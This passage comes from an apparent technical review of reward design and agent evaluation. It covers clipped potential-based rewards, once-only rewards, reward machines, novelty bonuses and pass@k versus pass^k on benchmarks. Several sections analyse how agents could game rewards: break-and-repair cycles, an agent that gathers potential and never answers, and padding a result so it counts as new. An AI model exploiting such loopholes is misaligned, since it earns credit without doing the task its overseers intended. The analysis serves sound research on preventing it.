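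Chen and colleagues do not claim that the clipped reward preserves the best policy. They say the proof may not apply because of clipping, discounting and the comparison of runs within groups. They found no sign of farming, but it could appear with a more capable agent or in a task with more opportunities to break and repair things.

Clipping may have done more harm by withholding credit. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, opening the right product can satisfy several requirements at once. DARS completed 63.0 percent of purchases with a clipping limit of 0.3 and 67.7 percent with a limit of 1, which never reduces the credit. GiGPO completed 65.9 percent. Chen and colleagues caution that they compared these settings on the same tasks they used to report the result.

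The last column of the table shows a fix that keeps each reward small. The program stores whatever it cuts off and adds it to the next reward, so the total matches the real change in progress if the episode lasts long enough. Chen and colleagues wrote and tested this version but did not train an agent with it.

### Whether SWE-MILE has the same weakness

SWE-MILE clips its rewards when the agent has to write a whole repository from a specification, but not when it fixes bugs. In the repository task, the potential is the number of tests that pass, and each edit can lose at most 6 points or gain at most 3, before a weight of 0.1. The limit on losses is larger in order to penalize damage more heavily, but the rule still has the weakness found in DARS. If one edit breaks 20 tests, the agent loses only 6 points. If it then restores them three at a time, it gains 20 points over seven edits, for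 a net reward of +14 before weighting.

SWE-MILE gives each step its own reward plus "backward credit", which is 0.2 times the discounted sum of later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9. GiGPO instead adds up all later rewards at full weight. For the edit that broke the tests, the rewards for the seven repairs add up to 13.6 after discounting, so SWE-MILE gives the edit a credit of −6 + 0.2 × 13.6, or about −3.3. Even an endless series of repairs at 3 points each would add only 5.4, less than the 6-point penalty, so the rewards from a cycle alone always discourage the edit that starts it.

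Without clipping, the step just before the damaging edit would receive a credit of −1.2 from the cycle, because the loss of 20 comes sooner than the repairs. With clipping, it receives +1.4, so training discourages the damaging edit but encourages the step that led up to it. Clipping also favours small edits over large ones even when nothing breaks, since one edit that makes 20 tests pass earns 3, while seven smaller edits that together make the same tests pass earn 20.

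Backward credit on its own is less of a problem. Suppose a bug-fixing agent loses potential d and regains it k steps later. The damaging step gets −d + 0.2 × 0.9ᵏ × d, which is never better than −0.82d. Steps between the damage and the repair still get some positive credit, even if they contributed nothing.

Cui and colleagues argue that rewarding differences in potential naturally prevents reward hacking. That holds for the unclipped reward, since breaking and repairing a test then yields no net reward, but they do not examine such cycles under the clipped rule. Their results show no sign that agents exploited clipping. An agent that broke and repaired tests for reward would probably take more turns, but on NL2Repo-Bench, a benchmark for writing whole repositories, their trained agent averaged 90 turns and scored 33.1, compared with 124 turns and 28.0 for GRPO.

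When consecutive edits change the same set of files, SWE-MILE can run the tests once for all of them and divide the net change equally among them. This may also help, because a break and a repair within such a group cancel before any clipping. But merging saved only about three of roughly 30 test runs per attempt, so it would not catch most break-and-repair cycles.

ViStep-RL also caps part of the weight it gives an action after calculating the reward. This part stops growing once the potential changes by 0.05. In a graph with ten equal conditions, losing three in one action counts as −0.25 in this part, and regaining them one by one counts as a total of +0.75. However, ViStep-RL weights each action by its own reward alone, so it always discourages the action that loses the conditions. The update also uses at most two or four actions from each run, depending on model size.

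### What discounting and group comparisons change

Ng, Harada and Russell's formula multiplies the new potential by γ. The agent methods use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which matches the original formula only when there is no discounting. Suppose an agent raises the potential from 0 to 1 and loses the gain ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the plain difference gives a total discounted reward of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. The original formula gives 0, because it subtracts 0.05 for each step on which the agent holds the gain. DARS uses the plain difference with a discount factor of 0.95, so it can reward temporary progress even without clipping.

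ProCredit avoids this by not discounting. When Ma and colleagues tried a discount factor of 0.95, the completion rate fell by 3 points with the smallest of their three models, 10 with the middle one and 13 with the largest. They attribute the drop to discounting favouring short runs. When every attempt at a task succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in more than 90 percent of cases with discounting, compared with 5 to 16 percent without it. The agents learned to take fewer turns, and their accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard tasks, where they needed those turns.

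Exact shaping can have no effect when a method compares attempts within a group. If final potentials are zero and there is no discounting, shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every attempt at a task, and subtracting the group's average removes it. The shaping also cancels when a method compares the full returns of actions taken from the same state. A learner that bootstraps can still benefit, because it receives useful feedback before the episode ends.

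ProCredit's effect comes from keeping the final potential and from comparing each turn's return with an average over all turns of all attempts, regardless of the potential when the turn began. Ma and colleagues tested the first of these alone by adding final progress to each attempt's score. With the smallest model, this gave 65.4 percent, compared with 66.3 for GRPO and 71.5 for the full method. Most of the gain therefore came from crediting progress at the turn where it happened.

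Many group methods also divide by the standard deviation of the scores, so the size of a reward no longer determines the size of its effect. Suppose two failed attempts pass 40 and 50 percent of the checks, and ProCredit scores them 0.20 and 0.25. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these scores into −1 and +1. If the second attempt had succeeded and scored 1.5, the results would still be −1 and +1. At this stage, a small difference in partial progress on a task the agent always fails counts as much as the difference between failure and success. When ProCredit compares individual turns, it subtracts an average but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the differences between scores keep their relative sizes.

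### When the potential measures the wrong thing

A potential can rule out loops and still point the agent in the wrong direction. If the mathematical conditions hold, a poor potential leaves the best policy unchanged but can make that policy harder to find. Otherwise, the agent may settle on a different policy.

Chen and colleagues saw this when they trained agents to answer questions with a search engine. Their graph contained the facts needed for the answer, followed by the answer itself. When the reward from this graph was the only addition to the training, the agent eventually made three searches on every question, never answered and scored zero. It had gained most of the potential by finding the facts, and it kept that potential when it ran out of turns.

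Adding a reward for supported answers and penalties for unsupported or missing ones fixed the problem. On questions kept out of training, the agent trained with the combined reward answered 41.6 percent correctly, compared with 39.5 percent for GiGPO. With the answer rewards alone, the agent answered only 24.6 percent correctly because it stopped searching.

The structure of the graph matters too. In WebShop, the size and colour of a product are separate requirements, so a mistake about one should not reduce the credit for the other. Chen and colleagues replaced this graph with a chain in which every condition depended on those before it. The rewards still followed the change in potential, but the share of completed purchases fell from 63.2 to 49.0 percent.

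Even with automatic tests, someone has to decide what counts as progress. ProCredit gives every acceptance check the same weight, and SWE-MILE gives equal weight to tests of the same kind. If five tests cover a minor formatting rule and one covers the central function, an agent that fixes only the formatting appears to have done most of the work. It cannot earn that credit again by breaking and repairing the formatting, but it still receives five times as much credit as it would for repairing the function.

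## Paying once, and when to clear the record

A potential subtracts credit when the agent loses progress. A more direct fix is to let the agent keep the credit but never give it twice. The designer keeps a record of the achievements that have already earned a reward, and the reward rule checks it before giving another. In the delivery game, the robot earns a point the first time it puts parcel A down in the office, and A goes on the record. Lifting A and putting it back then earns nothing at any discount factor, and clipping cannot reopen the loop because there is no second reward to clip.

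However, recording which rewards have already been given does not penalize the robot for undoing its work. The robot could deliver A, carry it back to the store room and still keep the point, whereas a potential-based reward would deduct the point. Once-only rewards therefore suit achievements that last, or that matter only the first time.

### Why the record belongs in the state

Suppose a robot starts in a west room that contains a button. At each step it can press the button or move to the east room. Moving east gives 1 point and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. If every press gives a point, the best plan is to press forever and never leave, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If only the first press gives a point, the best plan is to press once and then leave, which is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

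To follow this plan, the robot needs to know whether it has already pressed the button. If the state contains only the room, the once-only reward is not Markov, because it depends on the past as well as on the current state and action. A robot without memory must then behave the same way before and after the payment. If it presses with probability p at each step, its value is

1 + 0.9p(1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p),

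which is highest, at 1.52, when p is about 0.76.

| Reward rule | What the robot observes | Best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every press pays | Room | Press forever | 10 |
| First press pays | Room and flag | Press once, then leave | 1.90 |
| First press pays | Room | Press 76% of the time | 1.52 |
| First press pays, no random choices | Room | Always press, or leave at once | 1.00 |

The flag is one bit that records the first press, as in the two-state example from Thiébaux and colleagues, and it makes the problem Markov again. Sometimes the step number is enough without a flag. Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in a deterministic environment with a fixed start, a policy that observes the current state and step number can do as well as one that observes the whole history. Here the robot would press at step 0 and leave at step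 1. If the button sometimes stuck, the robot could no longer tell from the step number whether it had earned its point.

An agent with a good enough memory of its own can also work out what is on the record. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested this with novelty bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching situations that are new to the agent. In one task, the agent had to find an invisible path across a grid, and any wrong step reset its position. A bonus for novelty within the episode raised the success rate of an agent with a recent memory design, GatedDeltaNet, from 17 to 63 percent. An agent with an older design, the LSTM, improved only from 14 to 17 percent, and an agent without memory fell from 6.2 to 0.2 percent. The memoryless agent did badly even without the bonus because the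 task requires remembering the path. The bonus may have made it worse because it could not tell which squares still carried one. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) warns that bonuses of this kind turn a Markov task into a partly observed one and may bias the learner's value estimates.

Language models may not learn to keep such a record from reward alone. In a preliminary test in *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a language-model agent trained with reinforcement learning learned the local part of a task but did not learn to track a hidden running count within the training budget. The agent had to act without writing out any reasoning, so it could not write the count down.

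### Reward machines

A reward machine runs alongside the environment, tracks the current stage of the task and sets the reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by five parts: a finite set U of machine states, a starting state u₀, a set F of final states, a rule δᵤ for moving between states, and a rule δᵣ for the reward in each state. A separate labelling function translates each step in the environment into events, such as "button pressed", which the machine uses to move between states.

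The button needs two machine states besides the final one. In the "unpaid" state, a press gives 1 point and moves the machine to "paid". In the "paid" state, a press gives nothing. Moving east gives 1 point from either state and ends the episode. The reward is Markov over pairs of environment state and machine state, so the agent should observe both.

A reward machine can also give credit for repetition that deserves it. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot delivers coffee to an office. The machine changes state when the robot picks up the coffee and gives a reward when the robot reaches the office. If the machine then returns to its starting state, the robot gets a point for each new coffee it delivers but nothing for stepping in and out of the office without one. A designer can reward a security robot's nightly round in the same way.

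Because the machine is finite, it cannot count visits without limit. It can reward the first five visits to a room, but it cannot give a bonus that keeps shrinking with every visit. It can also become large, since rewarding each of three parcels once, in any order, takes eight states, and each further parcel doubles that number.

Researchers have begun to use language models to write these machines. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o turn task descriptions into machine states, transitions and the code that detects events. A second model criticized the drafts, and a person could correct them. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents then learned from the machines in grid worlds, a Minecraft-like game and simulated robotics. When one agent trained on up to ten tasks at once, it struggled if it received the machine's rewards without a description of the machine's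 current state, but its success rate stayed high when it received both. The description told the agent its current subgoal as well as what it had completed, so the improvement does not come only from restoring the Markov property.

### Submodular rewards

A payment record need not be all-or-nothing, because a second photograph of nearly the same place may still add a little information. Submodular rewards cover such cases. Let F(A) be the value of a set A of things the agent has visited or collected. F is submodular if, whenever B contains everything in A and v is not in B,

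F(A with v added) − F(A) ≥ F(B with v added) − F(B).

In other words, an item adds at least as much to a collection as to any larger one that includes it. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of an agent that must collect a fixed number of items from each of several groups. Its reward is the sum of min(nᵢ, dᵢ), where nᵢ is the number collected from group i and dᵢ is the number required. If an office orders two boxes of paper and one of toner, a robot that brings three boxes of paper and one of toner scores 2 + 1 = 3, because the third box of paper adds nothing.

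Their learning method rewards each step with the increase in F, so revisiting a place earns no reward. But storing the full set of visited places in the state makes the number of states grow exponentially. Prajapat and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible score in every such problem, even in deterministic environments. In a restricted class where each action almost always leads to its intended state, their method reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63 percent.

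Submodularity prevents double counting only within the set the designer applies it to. In a drone example from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026), a team earns a reward at each step equal to the number of distinct objects it covers. Two drones above the same object earn 1 point between them. But the reward depends only on the drones' current positions, so a team that hovers over the same objects earns the same points at every step. This reward is reasonable for surveillance, but not for a survey that needs to record each object only once.

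### First unlocks in Crafter

Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, rewards 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe and defeating a zombie. In *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, Hafner (2021) designed it to give 1 point the first time the player unlocks each achievement in an episode. The player also loses 0.1 points for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one recovered, so getting hurt and then healing gives no net reward.

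Zhou and Garg (2023), in *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward*, write the rule for first unlocks as a formula. If gₜ is the achievement completed at step t, the reward is

rₜ = 1(gₜ is an achievement) × Π 1(gₜ ≠ gₜ′), multiplied over all earlier steps t′.

A single earlier match makes the product zero. Zhou and Garg point out that this reward is not Markov in the game's own state, but becomes Markov if the state also includes the set of completed achievements. With 22 achievements, there are 2²², or about 4.2 million, possible sets. Since any two rewarded steps in an episode must unlock different achievements, their program can learn to tell the achievements apart even though each one gives one point.

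Crafter does not show the agent which achievements have already been rewarded. The agent sees an image of its surroundings and inventory, and the rules forbid it to read the achievement counts. It can tell from a pickaxe in the inventory that the player has made one, but it needs memory to be sure whether the player has defeated a zombie, because that leaves nothing in the inventory.

Human experts averaged a return of 14.3 in Hafner's tests, and the best learning algorithm, limited to a million steps, averaged 9.0. *ZeroHero* (2026) reports higher results, with averages of 16.90 distinct achievements for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 15.00 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 19.19 for a policy with only 12.6 million parameters trained on a billion decisions in the game. The language models played from text and the small policy from images, under different protocols, so the ranking is only rough.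 Collecting more wood would not have raised any agent's number.

### Clearing the counts at each episode

Crafter clears its record at every reset because each episode takes place in a new world. For novelty bonuses, the right time to clear the record is less obvious. If visit counts restart each episode, the agent can earn bonuses for the same places again. If the counts never restart, the bonus eventually disappears, even for a place that leads to unexplored territory.

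Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, illustrate both problems with a world of four states. The agent always starts in A and can move to B or D. From B it goes to C, and then moves back and forth between the two. Once in D, it cannot leave. Its only reward is for novelty. A good exploration policy should sometimes choose B and sometimes D.

Their actual bonus also depends on how rare a change in the environment is, but a simpler one shows the problem. Suppose the Nth visit to a state gives a bonus of 1/N, and an episode lasts six moves. Going to B yields 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ⅓ + ⅓, or 3.67, because the agent divides its visits between two states. Going to D yields 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕ + ⅙, or 2.45. If the counts reset to zero at the start of every episode, B always yields more, so the best policy never visits D.

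Keeping the counts solves that problem at first. After one episode in B and C, a second would yield only 1.23, so D becomes the better choice. But with enough visits, every bonus approaches zero. Once all rewards are zero, every policy is equally good, so the agent has nothing left to learn from.

Parisi and colleagues instead clear the counts at random, with probability p at every step. New episodes then often begin with the old counts, so frequently visited states tend to have higher counts and give smaller bonuses. The agent also cannot clear the counts by ending the episode. Parisi and colleagues recommend that p be at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor for the bonus. Discounting by γ is equivalent to summing undiscounted rewards in a process that stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, and so lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. At γ = 0.99, that means clearing the counts at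 most once every 100 steps on average.

The reward is still not Markov, because the same state gives different bonuses at different times. Parisi and colleagues accept this because, they argue, bonuses change slowly in practice. That is true between clearings, but clearing the counts raises all the bonuses at once. They also note that clearing the counts at each episode works well when the task has its own rewards.

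### Per-episode and lifetime novelty compared

The better record depends on how much the episodes have in common. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) compared two bonuses in small dungeon games where the agent must reach an exit. The lifetime bonus was 1/√N, where N counts visits over all of training. The episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit in each episode. The record listed either the agent's positions or the text messages it received, such as a notice that it had found a key.

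| Game | Different maps | Record lists | Reward with lifetime bonus | Reward with per-episode bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 1 | Positions | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| MultiRoom | 3 | Positions | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| MultiRoom | 10 | Positions | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| MultiRoom | Unlimited | Positions | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| MultiRoom | Unlimited | Messages | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| KeyRoom | Unlimited | Messages | 0.97 | 0.89 |
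| Corridors | 1 | Positions | 0.96 | 0.10 |

In MultiRoom, the top-left corner may be a dead end on one map and the exit on another. With a lifetime record of positions, the agent gets a bonus for reaching that corner on the first map but not on the second. Messages mean much the same on every map, so a lifetime record of them still works. The per-episode bonus does badly in Corridors, where the map never changes, because a dead end explored in one episode counts as new in the next. Its results there varied widely between training runs.

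Multiplying the two bonuses, so that a state must be new both to the episode and to the agent's whole experience, gave more consistent results across the two kinds of game. Malegaonkar and colleagues later compared a purely per-episode bonus with one that also includes lifetime novelty. On the invisible path, the two performed similarly when the game rewarded only success. When it also rewarded each step forward along the path, the per-episode bonus reduced the success rate of RetNet, another memory design, from 75 to 61 percent, while with the combined bonus it was 78 percent. They attribute the difference to the agent receiving the per-episode bonus at every step, which interferes with the task's own reward, whereas it receives the combined bonus less often.

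### Records for language-model agents

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, keep a separate record for each episode and penalize repeated texts instead of rewarding new ones. The agent loses one fortieth of the reward for success whenever the environment returns a text it has already returned in that episode. Over an episode, this is equivalent to rewarding each new text and subtracting the same amount for every step after the first. The two amounts cancel exactly when a step reveals a new text, so the agent cannot gain by prolonging a run to see more of the environment.

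Dupty and colleagues trained two agents, identical except for the penalty, for 100 steps in the household environment ALFWorld. In rooms that neither agent had seen before, the penalty reduced repeated observations from 61.8 to 36.6 percent of steps. The agent with the penalty found the object it needed in 85.9 percent of episodes, compared with 64.8 percent for the agent without it.

In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) keep the record for longer. Their agent, JAMEL, explores web applications and earns 1 point when a step runs any part of the application's code for the first time. The record of code already run survives when the browser returns to the start page, because the goal is to cover as much of the application as possible, and opening the same menu after a reset covers nothing new. JAMEL learned by imitating another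 model's runs, each cut off after its last rewarded step.

The agent's memory has to last as long as the record. JAMEL compresses each past step into a single vector and keeps all the vectors. On ten unfamiliar applications, it earned an average of 20.7 points in 50 steps. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with its full history and screenshots, earned 20.9 but read about 22 times as much input. Two agents that shorten or summarize their history earned 8.4 and 5.9. Tian and colleagues suggest that these two agents stalled because they had discarded what they had already tried, although the agents also use different underlying models.

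In maths training, where an episode is a single answer, the record can cover all of training or only the current batch. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) tests both and describes how each can fail. With a lifetime record, the model could fill a whole batch with copies of whichever answer it had given least often. With a batch record, it could repeat the same varied set of answers in every batch and never try a new one. In the paper's experiments, the lifetime record led the model to solve more training problems, while the batch record produced more varied answers at the end of training.

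### When the record misjudges what is new

To reward each achievement only once, a record of past rewards needs a reliable test for whether two achievements are the same. If the test is too literal, an agent can earn a second reward by changing an irrelevant detail. Dupty and colleagues compare texts exactly, which works in ALFWorld because its messages follow fixed templates. On a web page that displays the time, the same test would count every observation as new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a bonus for search agents that retrieve a set of paragraphs no other run in the batch has retrieved. Adding one useless paragraph to the set is enough to make an old strategy count as new. An agent trained without the bonus gained more, although a hardware conflict cut short the training of the agent with the bonus.

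Song and colleagues treat mathematically equivalent answers as the same, so writing 0.5 instead of ½ earns no bonus. They also exclude the final answer from the training update, so that the model learns different ways of reasoning and not just to write unusual numbers. Randomness is harder to exclude. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) notes that early in exploration, per-episode bonuses give high rewards to random or uninformative states, because these keep looking unfamiliar.

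If the test for repeated achievements is too broad, the agent loses credit it deserves. A lifetime record of positions causes this in MultiRoom, and a record of collected keys would cause it in Montezuma's Revenge. Recording opened doors instead would reward each useful key and still block the loop in which the agent loses the key without opening a door. JAMEL's record has a similar problem, because ordering two different products may run the same code.

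But broad matching can be useful. Dupty and colleagues assume that all impossible actions produce the same error message, so after one failure, any other impossible action also incurs the penalty. In unfamiliar rooms, the penalty reduced the number of impossible actions per episode, not counting the first, from 10.1 to 5.1.

### Skills that need practice

An agent may need to repeat an achievement long after the reward for it has stopped. A Crafter player earns a point for its first piece of wood but needs more to build a table and tools. For the rest of the episode, collecting wood is useful only because it leads to other achievements, so the skill is harder to learn. The next episode rewards the first piece of wood again, so the agent keeps getting direct feedback on the skill. If the record lasted for all of training, an agent that had unlocked every achievement once would earn no more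 points for them, and that part of the reward would not discourage it from losing the skills.

Song and colleagues encountered a stronger version of this problem. Their most successful lifetime bonus subtracts 0.5 from 1/√N, so it becomes negative once the model has given an answer more than four times. The learner compares each answer's reward with the batch average, so the reward for correctness cancels out when every answer in a batch is correct. Only the negative bonus would remain, and training would push the model away from a correct answer it had learned. They therefore set the bonus to zero for any batch with only correct answers.

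## Scoring several attempts at the same task

An evaluator who runs an agent several times on one task has to decide how much credit to give repeated successes. Evaluators commonly use three scores, which differ in this respect.

### Mean success, pass@k and pass^k

Let p be the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent. Mean success, also known as pass@1, is simply p. The score pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. All k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

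pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The score pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed:

pass^k = pᵏ.

If an agent succeeds 70 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973, and its chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3) is 0.7³ = 0.343.

The first of these scores, pass@k, comes from code generation, where a model can write many short programs and tests can identify one that works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) introduced the standard estimator of pass@k, according to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026). Pass^k followed in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations.

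Since p is unknown, the evaluator makes n attempts, counts c successes, and asks what would have happened with only k of those attempts, chosen at random. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n. Of these, C(n − c, k) contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes, which gives

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

For example, if two of five attempts succeed, there are ten possible sets of three attempts. One set contains only failures, so the estimated pass@3 is 0.9. No set contains three successes, so the estimated pass^3 is 0. When k is 1, both formulas reduce to c/n.

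Both estimators are unbiased, meaning they give the right answer on average over many repetitions of the whole experiment. Any k of the n attempts are themselves k independent attempts, so each such set gives an unbiased estimate, and so does the average over all sets. The evaluator applies the formula to each task and then averages the results. Milletarì and Kundu point out that applying it to the benchmark's overall success rate generally gives a different number.

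### Six successes, three bugs

Suppose a coding agent makes three attempts at each of four bugs.

| Bug | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Successes | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Dates | Fixed | Failed | Fixed | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Search | Failed | Failed | Fixed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Upload | Failed | Failed | Failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 2 fixed | 1 fixed | 3 fixed | 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

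The agent fixed three of the four bugs, so a developer who reported its six successes as six fixed bugs would be double-counting. Dividing the six successes by the twelve attempts is fine, because it gives a success rate per attempt (0.5) rather than a number of bugs. The pass@3 score doesn't double-count either, because each bug adds at most 1 however many attempts fix it, as if a record of credited fixes were kept across all three attempts.

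### Twenty attempts at 507 tasks

The error would be harder to notice in a large benchmark. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, August 2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a set of 507 office tasks such as changing a hotel booking, refunding an order or giving an employee access to an application. The paper reports results for 18 language models, each of which attempted every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in about 6,740 of its 10,140 attempts, but those successes covered only 401 different tasks.

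Every attempt starts from the same restored database. The agent talks to a simulated user and acts through software tools. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, and the attempt fails if there are any missing or extra changes.

With 20 attempts and k = 20, the estimated pass@20 is the share of tasks the model solved at least once, and the estimated pass^20 is the share it solved every time. The last column counts the tasks the model solved on some attempts and failed on others.

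| Model | Mean success | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 334 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% | 358 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% | 347 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 408 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% | 415 |
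| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 8.7% | 386 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 84.6% | 3.6% | 411 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% | 411 |
| GLM-5.1 | 33.2% | 69.8% | 2.8% | 340 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.9% | 78.5% | 2.4% | 386 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 13.8% | 215 |
| o3-pro | 19.3% | 61.5% | 0.8% | 308 |
| Grok-4.3 | 14.4% | 46.0% | 0% | 233 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% | 29.2% | 0% | 148 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 4.7% | 25.4% | 0% | 129 |
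| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 3 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same mean success, but Opus 5 was more consistent across attempts at the same task. It solved 241 tasks on every attempt and 106 on none, while GPT-5.4 solved 128 on every attempt and 45 on none. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 also have about the same mean success, but Astra ranks second on pass^20 and eleventh on pass@20, while Kimi-K3 ranks first on pass@20.

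The pass^20 column comes from Li and colleagues' counts of tasks solved in all 20 attempts, because their published pass^20 figures are inconsistent. They describe using (c/n)ᵏ, which gives partial credit for near-misses. A task solved 19 times out of 20 adds 0.36 under that formula but nothing under the unbiased one. GPT-5.4's published figure is therefore 30.6 percent, although it solved only 25.2 percent of tasks every time. But Opus 5's published figure, 47.53 percent, is exactly its share of tasks solved every time, so the published figures understate its lead.

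Some of the inconsistency may come from the simulated user, which is a language model and words its replies differently each time. Li and colleagues had two other models check a sample of its replies for unsupported claims. These models flagged 10.4 percent of replies to GPT-5.4 and 1.7 percent of replies to Opus 5. Two people checked a sample of flagged replies across all models and agreed with only about half of the flags. But a single invented detail can end an agent's perfect record on a task, so the simulated user may account for part of the difference in pass^20 between these two models.

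### How pass@k misleads

The simplest mistake is to read pass@k as the success rate a user can expect from one attempt. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9 percent of Thinkingbox tasks at least once, but a single attempt succeeded only 57.4 percent of the time.

Comparisons of pass@k scores are misleading when k differs between systems. If one company reported pass@20 for Qwen3.8-27B and another reported pass@1 for Claude Opus 5, the Qwen model would seem to lead by 23 points. Opus 5 leads by 15 points when both models have one attempt, and Qwen3.8-27B leads by 10 when both have 20. The 20-attempt comparison is a fair measure of which tasks each model can solve at least once in that many attempts.

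A third problem arises when nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. A user who picks one of 20 answers at random gets the mean success rate, however high pass@20 is. To benefit from the extra attempts, the user needs a verifier, and the agent's own signal that it has finished is a poor one. Li and colleagues analyzed 79,853 failed Thinkingbox attempts and found that 67 percent ended cleanly, had changed something in the database and showed no error in the last tool response.

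For tasks like these, the user would also need a reset between attempts. About 43 percent of the failed attempts left behind an unintended change, such as an update to the wrong record. The benchmark restores the database before the next attempt, but a hotel's booking system has no such reset. An agent that gets the booking right on its fifth attempt may have made four wrong changes first, and pass@20 doesn't count them. In programming, a developer can usually discard a failed patch and lose only the computing time, so pass@k is closer to a success rate the developer can get in practice.

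### When a gap is only arithmetic

Any success rate between 0 and 1 produces a gap between pass@k and pass^k that widens as k grows, but evaluators often present the gap as a finding about inconsistency. The rate of 0.7 in the earlier example gives a gap of 63 points at k = 3, even though nothing about the agent changes between attempts.

A gap is easier to interpret when compared with the largest possible gap for the same mean, which occurs when every task has the same success rate. At the other extreme, if an agent always solves the same 70 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, mean success, pass@k and pass^k are all 0.7, so there is no gap. The next table makes this comparison for two Thinkingbox results and two from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which ran coding agents on the 500 software issues of SWE-bench Verified.

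| Model and benchmark | k | Mean success | pass@k | pass@k with equal tasks | pass^k | pass^k with equal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Thinkingbox | 20 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 100.0% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| GPT-5.4, Thinkingbox | 20 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 100.0% | 25.2% | 0.02% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |

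All four agents are much more consistent than the equal-task calculation predicts. Most of their successes come from tasks they usually solve, and most of their failures from tasks they usually fail. The useful finding in the Thinkingbox results is therefore how models with similar means differ, not that every model has a gap.

The same caution applies to a drop from mean success to pass^k. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents three times on each of 284 tasks, which involved answering questions about code, writing tests and reorganizing programs. GPT-5.4, run in OpenAI's Codex software, fell from a mean of 43.5 percent to a pass^3 of 29.2 percent. If every task had been equally hard for the agent, its pass^3 would have been only 8.2 percent. The comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 is more informative. They were only 3.3 points apart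 on mean success, at 31.6 and 34.9 percent, but 8.5 points apart on pass^3, at 14.4 and 22.9 percent.

In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) made simulated services fail at random, with error messages or delays, and raised the failure rate from 0 to 60 percent of calls. The models' pass@3 hardly changed, but pass^3 fell by as much as 24 points. They conclude that such faults mainly damage consistency, not peak capability. However, a uniform drop in the success rate could produce a similar pattern. If the rate fell from 0.9 to 0.8 on every task, pass@3 would fall from 0.999 to 0.992 and pass^3 from 0.729 to 0.512, a loss of 22 points. The two scores alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the faults harmed consistency in particular or just lowered performance overall. Reporting mean success at each failure rate would help to separate the two.

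### Eight successes in ten

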